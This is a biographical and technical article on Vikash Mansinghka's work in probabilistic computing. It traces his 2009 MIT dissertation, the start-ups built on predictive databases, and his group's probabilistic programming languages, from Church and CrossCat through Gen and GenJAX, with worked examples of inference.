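# Vikash Mansinghka: From an MIT Dissertation on Probabilistic Computation to Leading the Probabilistic Computing Project

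## Education at MIT and the 2009 dissertation

Vikash Mansinghka is a principal research scientist in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he leads the Probabilistic Computing Project. He argues that engineers should build computers and AI systems from programs that represent uncertainty explicitly. He has pursued that idea in his doctoral dissertation, at the start-up Navia Systems and in his research group's programming languages.

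All of Mansinghka's degrees are from MIT. He earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and mathematics in 2005, then a Master of Engineering in computer science, and a doctorate in 2009. The title page of his dissertation, *Natively Probabilistic Computation*, gives the doctorate as a PhD in Cognitive Science, while later biographies, such as the one for his talk at Purdue University, list it as a PhD in Computation. Either label fits the dissertation, because he wanted machines that could reason under uncertainty and also wanted to use them as models of the mind.

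His supervisor was Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models human learning as reasoning with probabilities. The committee also included Hal Abelson, Tom Knight and Tomaso Poggio, and Gerald Sussman had mentored him since his first undergraduate year. Abelson and Sussman wrote a well-known textbook that teaches programming through a dialect of Lisp. Their influence is plain in the dissertation, which starts from Lisp and borrows their method of building complex systems in layers. Knight urged him to break away from the conventional microprocessor but, Mansinghka recalls, also pointed out how many people had tried and failed.

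Mansinghka did most of the work with co-authors. He wrote the chapter about a programming language with Noah Goodman, Daniel Roy, Keith Bonawitz and Tenenbaum; the chapter about search with Roy, Eric Jonas and Tenenbaum; and the chapter about circuits with Jonas and Tenenbaum.

### Three coins

A generative model is a step-by-step description, with random choices, of how data could have come about. A probabilistic program is a generative model written as code. The dissertation's toy example is three flips of a fair coin. Each run of the program produces one possible world, such as heads, tails, heads. There are eight possible worlds, each with probability 1/8.

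Inference means working back from observed data to the probable values of what nobody observed. Suppose a friend looks at the coins and reports at least two heads. Four worlds fit the report (HHH, HHT, HTH and THH), and since they were equally probable before, each now has probability 1/4. Those new probabilities make up the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the possible explanations after the data are taken into account. The first coin shows heads in three of the four worlds, so the probability that it landed heads has gone up from 1/2 to 3/4. (The code in the dissertation asks for exactly two heads, which leaves three worlds and an answer of 2/3.)

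A sampler is a procedure that produces random outcomes with the right frequencies instead of calculating their probabilities. One way to answer the coin question with a sampler is to run the program many times and discard every run with fewer than two heads. About half the runs remain, and about three quarters of those begin with heads. This guess-and-check method, called rejection sampling, doesn't require listing the possible worlds or calculating a probability.

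### Why sample at all?

With three coins, listing the worlds is easier than running the program. But lists grow quickly. A hundred yes-or-no variables, just enough to mark each pixel of a ten-by-ten image as object or background, have 2^100 joint states, or about 10^30. There are more than 10 billion ways to sort a mere 16 objects into groups. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis H after data D as

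P(H | D) = P(H) P(D | H) / Σ P(H′) P(D | H′)

and the sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis H′.

Mansinghka traced much of the difficulty to a choice that programmers make without much thought. They usually represent a distribution as a function, or a table, that returns the probability of whatever state they put in. Such functions are awkward to chain. If A influences B and B influences C, then

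P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A)

with one term for each possible value of B. Every further link multiplies the terms. Written out in full, a chain with ten intermediate variables of ten values each needs a sum of 10^10 terms. A sampler for the same chain draws a value of B, passes it to the next step, draws again, and is finished after eleven draws. Its costs add up, just as they do when a programmer feeds the output of one ordinary function into another.

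The contrast is slightly overstated for simple chains, where a programmer can sum out one variable at a time and store the intermediate results. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. This method fails when many variables depend on one another at once, or when an intermediate variable is itself a large object, such as an image with 2^100 possible states. The argument for samplers is strong in these cases, which arise in perception and learning.

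A bigger problem is that rejection sampling may have to run the model many times, even though each run takes little computation. If a condition holds with probability p, it takes 1/p runs on average to get one that satisfies it. That means two runs for the coin question above, but 2^100 runs to see a hundred coins all land heads. Mansinghka acknowledged that the amount of computation needed when conditions are added was "only poorly understood", and he spent a good part of the dissertation trying to reduce it.

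His larger proposal was to rebuild the main layers of computing around samplers, from circuits up to programming languages. He summed this up in the slogan "Don't calculate probabilities; sample good guesses." He required each new layer to contain the ordinary, deterministic one as the special case with no randomness, and its parts to combine as freely as ordinary parts do.

### Church

The top layer is Church, a programming language that Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues presented in a 2008 paper and named after the logician Alonzo Church. Goodman and Mansinghka contributed equally to the paper, whose author line lists them as "The Pope" and "The Infidel". Church starts from Scheme, the Lisp dialect used in Abelson and Sussman's textbook, and adds random primitives such as `flip`, which tosses a coin. Whereas Scheme evaluates an expression to its value, Church draws a sample from the distribution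 that the expression defines. So `(= (flip) (flip))` is true half the time, because it tosses two coins, but if x holds the result of one toss, `(= x x)` is always true.

Church performs inference through a single operation, QUERY, which takes an expression and a condition and returns a sample of the expression's value given that the condition holds. QUERY is defined in five lines of Church. It evaluates the expression, returns the result if it meets the condition, and otherwise starts again. This is the coin procedure described above, and it works for any program whose runs are certain to end and whose condition has some chance of being met. A user writes the model and the question, and needs no new mathematics for each new model.

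This approach applies to a wide range of problems. In one example, Goodman and colleagues asked whether it had rained, given wet grass and a sprinkler that might have caused it. To learn the strength of each cause from other days' observations, they replaced the fixed numbers in the model with random draws and added those observations to the condition. Another example treats planning as inference. A player tries to get past square 5 before a game ends at a random moment, and may run a red light at a 0.7 risk of going back to the start. QUERY produced a sensible strategy in which the player runs the light more often near the start, where there is little to lose, than near the goal. Mansinghka also used Church to search for programs. Given random arithmetic expressions and the condition that the result equal 24, it returned answers such as 4 × 6 and 6 + (10 + 8).

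Memoizing a function means storing its result for reuse. In a deterministic language this only saves time, but in Church it also changes the meaning of a program, because it makes a random result permanent. If the program randomly generates rain for Tuesday, any later reference to Tuesday's weather returns the same result. Goodman and colleagues also defined a stochastic memoizer, which sometimes reuses an old result and sometimes draws a new one. With it, a few lines of code can describe models that sort data into groups without fixing the number of groups beforehand. Until then, statisticians had specified such models in a mixture of prose and formulas, with custom inference code for each.

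Rejection is impractical for most realistic conditions, so Church also had an approximate version of QUERY. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an inference method that repeatedly makes random changes to a guess so that, over time, the guesses follow the posterior distribution. Here the guess is a complete record of one run of the program. The method, whose basic idea Mansinghka credits to Goodman, picks one random choice in the record, makes it again, and updates everything that depended on it. It then keeps or undoes the change using a standard rule that compares the probabilities of the two records and of moving between them. It always undoes a change that breaks the condition.

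There was little evidence that this worked. The paper shows one run of the method on the sprinkler problem, with 30 steps of MCMC per sample, and the implementation did not yet handle programs that memoize. Goodman and colleagues wrote that it was "not yet efficient enough for typical machine learning applications". Roy (2011), a co-author of the paper, later proved in *Computability, inference and modeling in probabilistic programming* that some conditional distributions are not computable, so no inference algorithm, however slow, can handle every case. This does not contradict the guarantee for QUERY, which covers only conditions with a probability above zero. An exact match to a real-valued measurement has probability zero, so the rejection loop would never end. Roy also showed that inference becomes possible under extra assumptions, such as noise in the data, which many practical models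 satisfy. Church is important mostly for its design, which later languages from Mansinghka's group inherited.

### Systematic stochastic search

The middle layer is an algorithm, presented in *Exact and Approximate Sampling by Systematic Stochastic Search* (Mansinghka, Roy and colleagues, 2009), for problems with several very different good explanations, where MCMC tends to get stuck near one of them. Other popular methods fail in another way. If a hundred variables must be either all true or all false, a method that treats each variable separately calculates that each is true half the time, and so represents a distribution over two states as one over 2^100.

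Their algorithm builds a sample one variable at a time and decides at each step whether to keep the partial sample. Suppose two variables already have values, and the algorithm is adding a third that tends to match both. Each match has a weight of 3 and each mismatch a weight of 1. If the first two variables match, the third variable's two options have weights of 3 × 3 = 9 and 1 × 1 = 1, for a total of 10. If they differ, the third matches only one of them, so both options have a weight of 3 and the total is 6. The algorithm divides each total by the largest possible total, 10, to get the probability of keeping the pair. It therefore always keeps a matching pair and keeps a differing pair with probability 6/10. When it rejects a partial sample, it starts over. The completed samples have exactly the right frequencies.

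An adaptive version records the partial answers that led to rejection and proposes them less often. When the constraints make each answer either possible or impossible, this becomes backtracking, the classic method by which a program abandons dead ends in a puzzle. An approximate variant, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), does not use rejection. It carries many weighted partial answers forward as data arrive, copying good ones and dropping bad ones. Engineers had long used SMC to track moving objects.

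The tests mainly used Ising models, grids of two-valued variables that physicists use to study magnetism. On a grid of 10,000 variables in which neighbours strongly repel each other, the algorithm produced exact samples without a single rejection. This case is easy despite its size, because in a checkerboard pattern all neighbours have opposite values. Random mixtures of attraction and repulsion were much harder. With only 64 variables, the first sample took about 5,000 attempts, and after 100,000 attempts the rate had improved to roughly one sample per 1,000 attempts. On an artificial medical network of 20 diseases and 30 symptoms, Mansinghka found adaptation critical, because without it the algorithm cannot benefit from a partly correct diagnosis.

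The largest test was stereo vision, which recovers depth from two photographs taken side by side. The model had 61,344 variables, each with 30 possible values. Mansinghka suspected that exact sampling was out of reach at that scale, so he used the approximate variant with one and five guesses. It produced encouraging depth maps for the amount of computing, compared with a standard MCMC method. The approximate variant was related to existing methods, while the exact algorithm, the more original half of the work, had worked on small or specially structured problems.

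### Stochastic digital circuits

Hardware is the bottom layer of the stack. Ordinary chips consist of logic gates whose outputs depend only on their inputs. *Stochastic Digital Circuits for Probabilistic Inference* (Tenenbaum, Jonas and Mansinghka, 2008) introduced gates that also take in random bits and output a sample. An ordinary AND gate is a stochastic gate that uses no random bits.

Their basic component is a gate that flips a weighted coin. It takes a four-bit binary number, IN, and four fair random bits, which form a number, RAND, that is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 15. The gate outputs 1 if RAND < IN. For example, if IN is 0111, which is 7, then seven of the sixteen possible values of RAND (0 to 6) produce a 1, so the probability of a 1 is 7/16. The figure caption in the dissertation gives the right probability but prints the test as RAND ≤ IN, which would also include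 7 and make the probability 8/16.

Such gates combine like ordinary ones, and adding a memory register turns them into a machine that performs MCMC. Mansinghka and his co-authors focused on Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that redraws one variable at a time given the current values of its neighbours. Variables on a grid can be divided into black and white, like the squares of a chessboard. No two black squares share a side, so the circuit redraws all the black variables at once, then all the white ones. A full pass takes the same time for any grid that fits on the chip.

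Sampling also works with low-precision arithmetic. Mansinghka simulated stereo vision with probabilities reduced to 8 bits and found the depth map only slightly worse than at full precision. He also calculated that if random faults gave each variable in a small network a 1 in 100 chance of flipping on every cycle, the long-run distribution would stay very close to the correct one. Conventional design requires fault rates around 1 in 100 million. He describes the result as still reasonable at a fault rate of 50 percent, but this is hard to believe as stated, because a bit that flips half the time is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of what the circuit computed.

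Only some of the hardware results came from physical circuits. The group implemented Gibbs circuits on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), commercial chips whose wiring a designer can reconfigure, and measured their clock rate, size and clock cycles per sample. The circuits got their random bits from a pseudorandom number generator, which is deterministic. The depth maps and the fault results came from simulation and numerical calculation. The figures for price and speed on large problems were estimates, extrapolated from the measured circuits to arrays of many chips.

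The best-known of these estimates is for real-time stereo vision. Mansinghka assumed 5,000 passes over each image of 320 by 240 pixels, or 76,800 in total. That makes about 380 million samples per frame, or roughly 10 billion per second at 24 frames a second. He estimated that about $300 worth of FPGAs could reach that rate, excluding the price of circuit boards, power and cooling. For conventional processors, he generously assumed no communication overhead and only 20 clock cycles per sample.

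That March, Mansinghka and Jonas applied for a patent on the circuits, *Combinational Stochastic Logic* (2009). Working prototypes of larger systems came later and fulfilled much of their promise. In *Building fast Bayesian computing machines out of intentionally stochastic, digital parts* (2014), they reported a chip design for depth and motion perception that ran 500 times faster than hand-optimised code on an ordinary workstation. A second design, which sorted images of handwritten digits into groups, was about 2,000 times faster than optimised software, with a factor of about 256 coming from updating all the pixels at once. These gains are large, but the comparison was with general-purpose processors, and each circuit served one family of models. The gates still ran on ordinary digital logic with pseudorandom numbers, so computing with physically noisy parts remained untested. Jonas developed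 the hardware further in his own doctoral dissertation under Tenenbaum, *Stochastic Architectures for Probabilistic Computation* (2014).

### The missing connections

A complete probabilistic computer would run Church programs on stochastic circuits. Nobody had built one by 2009, and Mansinghka devoted the fifth chapter of his dissertation to the reasons. His compiler, a program that translates models into circuit designs, handled only models with a fixed set of discrete variables, and engineers still had to design some of the logic by hand.

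Church programs can call themselves repeatedly and create new variables as they run, so their size is unknown in advance. A compiler would have to decide which parts to run in parallel and which to run in sequence on the same hardware. If it sent every part to its own processor, the machine would spend its time moving data. The hardware would also need units that could store and revise the record of a program's run, which no existing design offered. Mansinghka also wanted fast, parallel inference algorithms for arbitrary programs, for which rejection sampling and MCMC were only a start.

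The last obstacle was theoretical. Complexity theory classifies problems by how hard it is to compute a definite answer, and Mansinghka found little in it about how hard it is to draw a sample. Without such a theory, a programmer cannot tell which queries will finish in reasonable time. He conjectured that many problems that are intractable in the worst case become manageable when an approximate sample will do. He also acknowledged that programs that behave differently on every run are harder to test and debug, and he could not imagine the IRS keeping its accounts with them.

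The dissertation came from a department of brain and cognitive sciences, but it was one of three to receive that year's George M. Sprowls Award for the best doctoral theses in computer science, according to MIT CSAIL's *Students Honored for Outstanding Doctoral Theses*. It was also one of two that MIT nominated for the dissertation award of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, the same source reports. Graduate fellowships from the National Science Foundation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory helped pay for the work, as did gifts from Google and the drug company Eli Lilly.

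## Predictive databases and the companies built on them

Mansinghka helped start a company to build probabilistic computers before he finished his doctorate. In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, Jonas recalls starting the company, Navia Systems, in 2007 with "Vikash, Keith, Beau", the last two evidently their collaborators Keith Bonawitz and Beau Cronin. Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested, and the company eventually moved to Silicon Valley. By November 2010, when Mansinghka and Jonas gave a talk about the work at Berkeley, Mansinghka was Navia's chief technology officer and Jonas was responsible for its research on faster inference.

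Navia set out to build the probabilistic machines that the dissertation had proposed, and its founders tried their prototypes on biomedical data and computer vision. Jonas hoped to combine biological measurements, clinical histories and patient outcomes in a single model. He later called Navia "a scientific success but a commercial failure", without explaining why it failed. The next company sold an online service that needed no new chips.

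From 2010 to 2012 Mansinghka also served on the Information Science and Technology (ISAT) advisory board of DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. His biographies give the dates but not what he worked on there. DARPA later helped fund his research on databases.

### Prior Knowledge and Veritable

Jonas writes that Prior Knowledge rose "out of the ashes of Navia", which could mean either a new company or the old one renamed. In a press release, Prior Knowledge (2012) gave its own founding date as August 2011 and reported a $1.4 million seed round with Founders Fund that closed in February 2012. Cronin also counts two companies, both backed by Founders Fund, in a professional profile reposted by Icebreaker Labs, so the founders regarded Prior Knowledge as a second company.

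The legal history is less clear. Trea's patent list, *Vikash K. Mansinghka*, lists an August 2011 application for configurable probabilistic circuits under Navia's name, but lists the patent, granted in 2014, under Prior Knowledge's. So Prior Knowledge ended up with Navia's inventions. A sale of assets, a merger or a formal change of name could explain this, but neither Jonas nor Cronin says which it was.

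Mansinghka's role at Prior Knowledge is also unclear. His MIT Quest for Intelligence biography, *Vikash Mansinghka*, lists him as a co-founder, and the biography he supplied for his Purdue talk credits him with having "co-founded and led" the start-up that Salesforce bought. But Jonas was its chief executive by August 2012. When Jonas thanks his colleagues there, he names Vimal, Cap, Max and Beau, and mentions Mansinghka only in connection with Navia and their research. Perhaps the Purdue biography treats Navia and Prior Knowledge as one venture. None of these accounts gives Mansinghka's title at Prior Knowledge or the date he left.

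The company's product, Veritable, was a predictive database. Unlike an ordinary database, it could estimate values that nobody had entered, because it learned how the columns of a table relate to one another. Software developers sent their data to Veritable over the internet and got predictions back, without needing to know statistics. In August 2012 the company announced a pilot, which had not yet produced results, to look for public health trends in Practice Fusion's large collection of anonymised medical records.

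Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, bought Prior Knowledge on the day before Thanksgiving in 2012. VentureBeat reported that the parties did not disclose the terms and that Veritable would close on December 5. Veritable had entered public beta that July, and five months was too short to show whether a predictive database could support a business. Jonas joined Salesforce as its chief predictive scientist and stayed until 2014, according to the MIT Club of Northern California. Salesforce also acquired rights to the circuit designs, and two further patents on them appeared under its name in 2017 and 2022.

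### How CrossCat models a table

In the abstract for the Purdue talk, Mansinghka wrote that the machine learning in predictive databases came from a 40-line probabilistic program. The program was very probably a version of CrossCat, short for cross-categorization, which Mansinghka, Shafto and colleagues described in full in *CrossCat* (2015). Three of the paper's six authors listed addresses at Prior Knowledge, and some of the results came from a commercial implementation.

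CrossCat grew out of research on how people categorise things. A dolphin belongs with cows by anatomy and with sharks by habitat. Both groupings are valid, but they explain different facts. A standard clustering method produces a single grouping for the whole table, so if it groups animals by anatomy, it treats the columns about habitat as noise.

CrossCat avoids this by first dividing the table into groups of columns that seem related, then clustering the rows separately within each group. In a bank's table of customers, income, missed payments and loan defaults might form one group of columns, while phone model and preferred language form another. Each customer would then belong to one cluster based on finances and another based on phone model and language.

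The generative model behind this has three steps:

1. It assigns each column to a group at random, favouring groups that are already large. A group with m columns has weight m, and a new group has weight α, a number that the method also learns. If six columns form groups of four and two, and α is 1, the seventh joins the larger group with probability 4/7, joins the smaller with probability 2/7 and starts its own with probability 1/7.
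2. Within each group of columns, it assigns the rows to clusters by the same rule.
3. For each cluster and column, it chooses a simple distribution and draws the data from it. A yes-or-no column gets a weighted coin, and a numerical column gets a bell curve.

As with Church's stochastic memoizer, nobody has to choose the number of groups beforehand.

CrossCat infers the groupings from a table by starting with a random arrangement and improving it with Gibbs sampling, the method Mansinghka's circuits used. It takes one row, calculates how well its values fit each existing cluster and a possible new one, and reassigns the row at random according to those probabilities. It moves columns between groups in a similar way. A full pass takes time proportional to the number of rows. In their experiments, Mansinghka and colleagues ran 100 to 1,000 passes for each sample and collected roughly 10 to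 100 samples, each a complete model of the table.

### Asking a question

BayesDB, which Mansinghka created in his research group at MIT, lets people query such models in a language similar to SQL, the standard language for databases. A user can ask for the probable value of an empty cell, simulated rows, or the probability that two columns are related.

Suppose that a bank wants to know how likely a new customer is to default, and knows only the customer's income. In one CrossCat model, income and default are in the same group of columns, and the rows form two equally large clusters, A and B. If this income is four times as common in A as in B, the customer belongs to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. The default rate is 10% in A and 60% in B, so

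P(default) = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20

The predicted rate is 20%. A program that assigned the customer only to the more likely cluster would have predicted 10%, and the bank would have underestimated the risk by half. The customer's phone model doesn't affect the prediction because it is in another group of columns. The calculation uses only known values, so it also works when entries are missing.

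BayesDB then averages over the available models. If a second model gave 30%, the average of the two would be 25%. BayesDB can also use the models to estimate the probability that income and default are related. If the two columns share a group in 45 of 50 models, the estimate is 0.9.

These predictions apply to customers like those already in the table. The bank can't use them to work out what would happen if it raised someone's income. CrossCat by itself finds only statistical relationships, although VentureBeat wrote that Veritable found causal ones. CrossCat also treats the rows as a random sample from a population, which is a poor description of data such as a year of daily share prices. Because it treats columns as independent within each cluster, it needs many clusters to approximate even a straight-line relationship between two numeric columns.

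### Evidence that it works

One published test of CrossCat used a table of people's common-sense judgments about animals' properties. CrossCat received no category hints and divided the properties into three groups. It used the mainly anatomical properties to cluster the animals into mammals, birds, invertebrates, and amphibians with reptiles. It used habitat and behaviour to cluster them into land predators, sea animals, flying animals, and other land animals. The third group held miscellaneous properties, and there CrossCat put every animal except the frog into one cluster. A typical run took about 100 passes.

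The result is appealing because people already know how to classify animals and can check it by eye. But Mansinghka and colleagues displayed a single sample, and the evidence is that its categories look sensible. With a table of hospital costs or gene activity, a user can't so easily tell a real pattern from a chance one.

They also tested tables with up to 10 million cells, including voting records, hospital data and images of handwritten digits. An earlier test of a similar model, by the statisticians Abel Rodriguez and Kaushik Ghosh, had used a gene table of 148 by 500, or 74,000 cells. CrossCat's predictive accuracy was described only as "competitive" with the alternatives. That may be enough for a database, where one model has to serve queries about any column, but someone who needs to predict a single column has less reason to switch.

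Kepler's third law, which relates an orbit's duration to its size, gave one test of BayesDB a firmer standard of correctness. In *Probabilistic Data Analysis with Probabilistic Programming* (2016), Feras Saad and Mansinghka searched a database of satellites for records that probably violate the law. They combined the law with a model learned from the data, in under 50 lines of code. If someone has entered an orbit's duration in hours in a column of minutes, for example, the law shows that the entry can't be right. CrossCat alone would have had to learn the relationship from examples, some of them wrong. This approach requires a known law, and most business tables have none.

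### Empirical Systems and Explain Data

In 2016, Mansinghka made his second attempt to sell this kind of software, founding Empirical Systems with Richard Tibbetts and Madeleine Thompson. Tibbetts, the chief executive, had co-founded StreamBase, a real-time data analysis company, and had been a visiting researcher in Mansinghka's group, according to the MIT Probabilistic Computing Project's *Former Members*. Thompson came from Google and led the engineering. Mansinghka was scientific advisor and continued to lead his group at MIT.

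The company focused on what Tibbetts called "small data", where information is sparse or expensive and a customer would normally hire a statistician. It had raised $2.5 million and had eight people when Tableau, which makes charting and business analysis software, bought it in June 2018, GeekWire reported. Tableau did not disclose the price. In its announcement, Tableau (2018) said the engine could detect relationships between variables, fill in missing values and simulate data, much as BayesDB did. The staff joined Tableau, which planned a research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Salesforce bought Tableau in 2019 and so came to own the successors of both of Mansinghka's database companies.

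The main documented result is Explain Data, a feature of Tableau 2019.3. A user picks a point on a chart, such as a month of poor sales, and the software fits hundreds of models to look for possible explanations. When Tibbetts first tried Empirical's engine on Tableau's sample data for an imaginary shop, it quickly showed that the shop was discounting its tables too heavily.

In an interview, Tableau's *How Explain Data's MIT origins helped bring AI to the analyst*, Tibbetts credits Mansinghka with creating BayesDB. He describes its two main ideas as automating the analysis that a trained statistician would do and letting people query the resulting model. He says that BayesDB "inspired" the Empirical engine, which now powers Explain Data, but that the company built a new engine with new algorithms and new kinds of query. BayesDB's influence is therefore well documented, but Tibbetts does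 not say that any of its code survives in Tableau, and he does not mention CrossCat. Explain Data also mostly hides the querying from users. Tibbetts argues that people who wonder why sales are down may not realise that they have a statistical question, so Explain Data doesn't require them to write a query.

### GenSQL

Mansinghka's group returned to the query language with GenSQL, a successor to BayesDB. *GenSQL* (Huot, Ghavami and colleagues, 2024) appeared at PLDI, a leading programming languages conference. Two of its nine authors worked at Digital Garage, a Tokyo technology company, and Saad had moved to Carnegie Mellon University.

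GenSQL adds a few probabilistic operations to ordinary SQL, so one query can combine stored records with a model's predictions. For example, a hospital could search for all patients over 60 whose blood pressure is improbable given their other measurements. GenSQL would read the ages from the table and use the model to calculate how improbable each blood pressure is. The models can come from several probabilistic programming languages, and users can write them by hand, have software learn them from data, or combine the two approaches. GenSQL also has a precise mathematical definition, which BayesDB lacked. Huot and colleagues used it to prove under what conditions a query returns the answer that its model implies. The proofs don't establish that the model itself is right, so a query that uses a poor model can still return the wrong patients.

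Accuracy therefore needs separate tests. Huot and colleagues tried GenSQL on two real problems, finding anomalies in clinical trial data and generating synthetic data for a virtual laboratory, and found that it captured the data's complexity more accurately than common baselines. On a set of benchmark queries, it ran 1.7 to 6.8 times as fast as its closest competitor and about as fast as code written by hand for each task. The comparison with handwritten code matters more for the intended users, who could not have written that code themselves.

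## The Probabilistic Computing Project: its languages and its people

Mansinghka's research group at MIT grew alongside his companies. The MIT Probabilistic Computing Project dates the first departure of a member to 2012, the year Salesforce bought Prior Knowledge, so the group was active by then. He has led it as an Intelligence Initiative Fellow, a postdoctoral researcher, a research scientist and now a principal research scientist. In 2015, six years after his doctorate, he still gave his title as postdoctoral researcher, although the group already had its own engineers and doctoral students.

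US defence agencies have helped pay for the work. *Gen* (Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues, 2018), a technical report on the group's main language, acknowledges support from an Air Force contract and a Defense Department fellowship, as well as from the Aphorism Foundation, an MIT research consortium, and an AI ethics fund of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Center. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, DARPA also supported Gen, and Mansinghka was a principal investigator on a DARPA project to model the common sense of an 18-month-old child. Later work received funding from a DARPA-sponsored semiconductor research programme.

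### Fitting a line with outliers

Church let people write a model and leave the inference to the system. But a model that takes ten lines to write can still be far too hard for a general-purpose inference method. The group addresses this with programmable inference, a language design in which users write their own inference method and the system automates its mathematics.

Suppose a scientist has 20 measurements. Eighteen lie close to a straight line, and two are wrong because the instrument slipped. A generative model of such data has three steps:

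1. It draws the line's intercept a and slope b at random, each between −2 and 2.
2. It labels each point an outlier with probability 0.1.
3. It puts an outlier at any height between −2 and 2. It puts every other point at a + bx, plus a small error with a standard deviation of 0.05.

A generic method called importance sampling runs the model to guess a line and a set of labels, without looking at the data, and then gives more weight to the guesses that fit. Suppose a guess is useful only if a and b are each within 0.05 of their true values. Each has a 1 in 40 chance, so the line has a 1 in 1,600 chance. The chance of labelling all 20 points correctly is 0.9^18 × 0.1^2, or about 0.0015. Together that makes roughly one useful guess in a million. (Guesses with a few wrong labels can still help, so the real odds are somewhat better.)

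A custom method can start from the points, as a person would, by picking two at random and guessing a line close to the one that joins them. The probability that neither point is an outlier is 18/20 × 17/19, or about 0.81, so most guesses are near the right line, provided the two points aren't too close together. The method then labels each point as an outlier or not based on its distance from the guessed line. The probability of being an outlier is 0.3% for a point exactly on the line, about 24% at a distance of 0.15, and nearly 100% at 0.5.

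These guesses are biased, because the method has already looked at the data. To correct for that, the system gives each guess a weight:

weight = (probability of the guess and the data under the model) / (probability that the method makes the guess)

So the more often the method proposes a line, the less that line counts each time. Working out these probabilities by hand is tedious, and a mistake produces wrong answers without warning. With programmable inference, the user writes the model and the guessing method as programs, and the system calculates the weights. The user still has to invent the method and make sure it can reach every explanation the model allows, which is why the method guesses a line near the two points and not exactly through them.

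Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*, ran a similar test with curves. They ran importance sampling with 100,000 guesses, near the limit of their graphics processor's memory. It found the likely outliers but left a wide spread of curves, several of which fitted badly. Their custom method alternated between redrawing the outlier labels by Gibbs sampling and moving the curve by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the probability to take longer steps. Its curves followed the good points closely, although the evidence for this is a set of plots.

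### Venture and Picture

Venture was an early general-purpose probabilistic language. In *Venture* (2014), Mansinghka, Daniel Selsam and Yura Perov argued that no existing probabilistic language suited general use. BUGS, the most widely used, was efficient because it restricted the models users could write. Church allowed a wider range of models but was less efficient.

Venture kept much of Church's freedom and also let users program the inference. It recorded which parts of a program's run depended on which others. In the line example, relabelling one point changes only that point's contribution to the total probability, so Venture could avoid recomputing the other 19. Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, credit Venture as perhaps the first language of its type to do this.

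One demonstration used the Automatic Statistician, a system from Zoubin Ghahramani's group that describes a series of measurements in English, for example as a rising trend with a yearly cycle. The group had found it very hard to build. In the Gradient Flow interview *Introducing model-based thinking into AI systems*, Mansinghka said his own group had reimplemented it in 60 lines of Venture. The Venture version treats each description as a small program and searches for one that fits the data. Feras Saad, then a doctoral student, led the work on a more general version, presented in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019). This system finds programs that could have produced a table or a time series, translates them into Venture, and calculates the probability that the process behind the data has a given property.

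Picture applied the same approach to vision. Tejas Kulkarni, another of the group's doctoral students, led the work. A Picture program contains a graphics program that draws faces from random inputs, and inference searches for the face whose drawing matches a photograph. This produces a 3D model that a user can rotate, whereas an ordinary face recognition system only attaches a name. Picture programs of about 50 lines could recover faces, human poses and other objects from single images. The research won an award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

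The 50 lines don't include the graphics software, which users could get ready-made. They do include hints about how to search, because the problems were too hard and too varied for fully automatic inference, as Mansinghka told Gradient Flow. Kulkarni finished in 2016 and joined Google DeepMind, which Mansinghka had also advised.

### Gen

Marco Cusumano-Towner created Gen as a doctoral student under Mansinghka and Tenenbaum. Its main advantage over Venture was speed. In the first benchmark in *A design proposal for Gen* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2018), a prototype ran about 7,500 times faster than Venture. It was as fast as Stan, a popular statistical language, and about 1.4 times slower than a sampler written by hand in Julia, the general-purpose language Gen is built on.

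InfoQ's *MIT Debuts Gen, a Julia-Based Language for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains Gen's design by distinguishing inference programs that are slow because they need too many steps from those that are slow because each step takes too long. Better guesses reduce the number of steps, and better compiled code shortens each one. Earlier systems tended to tie the two together by turning a model directly into a complete inference program. Gen instead turns the model into operations that users combine in ordinary code, such as running the model, calculating the probability of a particular run, or changing some of a run's random choices. Cusumano-Towner explains in his 2020 dissertation, *Gen*, that this lets programmers change the modelling language without rewriting the inference, and vice versa.

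Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues introduced the Gen system in the conference paper *Gen* (2019) and reported that it outperformed the best existing probabilistic languages, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. The group's public code, *Experiments for Gen, PLDI 2019* (probcomp, 2018), covers five problems: regression with outliers, the structure of time series, a model of an autonomous agent, object tracking and 3D body pose.

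The tracking test separates the two sources of speed. An object moves at roughly constant speed along a path of straight segments, and the program tracks it from noisy measurements. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo with two ways of guessing the next position. The generic one simulated the object's motion. The custom one, which they derived from the model by hand, gave accurate results in about a tenth of the time. They compared Gen with three other languages, Venture, Turing and Anglican, none of which accepted custom guesses for this algorithm. Gen was significantly faster than all three even with the generic guesses.

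The tenfold gain therefore depended on experts who could work out a better guess. This is hard to reconcile with MIT's promise, in its announcement, that novices could use Gen without dealing with equations. Novices can use the built-in methods, but they then face the same problem that the generic method had in the line example. Users may also have to rewrite their model to make it run faster. Gen's tutorial on the outlier problem, *Scaling with Combinators and the Static Modeling Language*, teaches them to move their code into a more restricted language and to mark repeated, independent steps so that the system can avoid recalculating them.

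By June 2019, Gen had users outside the group. Intel was working with MIT to estimate 3D poses from its depth cameras, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was developing applications of Gen for aerial robots in disaster relief. Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, praised Gen for not limiting users to its designers' choices.

### GenJAX

Many inference methods make thousands of independent guesses, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that apply one operation to many numbers at once. GenJAX brings programmable inference to GPUs. McCoy Becker and Mathieu Huot, who contributed equally to the GenJAX paper and are its first two authors, built the language on JAX, a Python library for array calculations. JAX's `vmap` operation converts code for one item into code for many, and GenJAX extends it to probabilistic programs. A user writes a method that makes one guess, applies `vmap`,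 and gets a method that makes 100,000. The running time hardly changes until the GPU reaches capacity.

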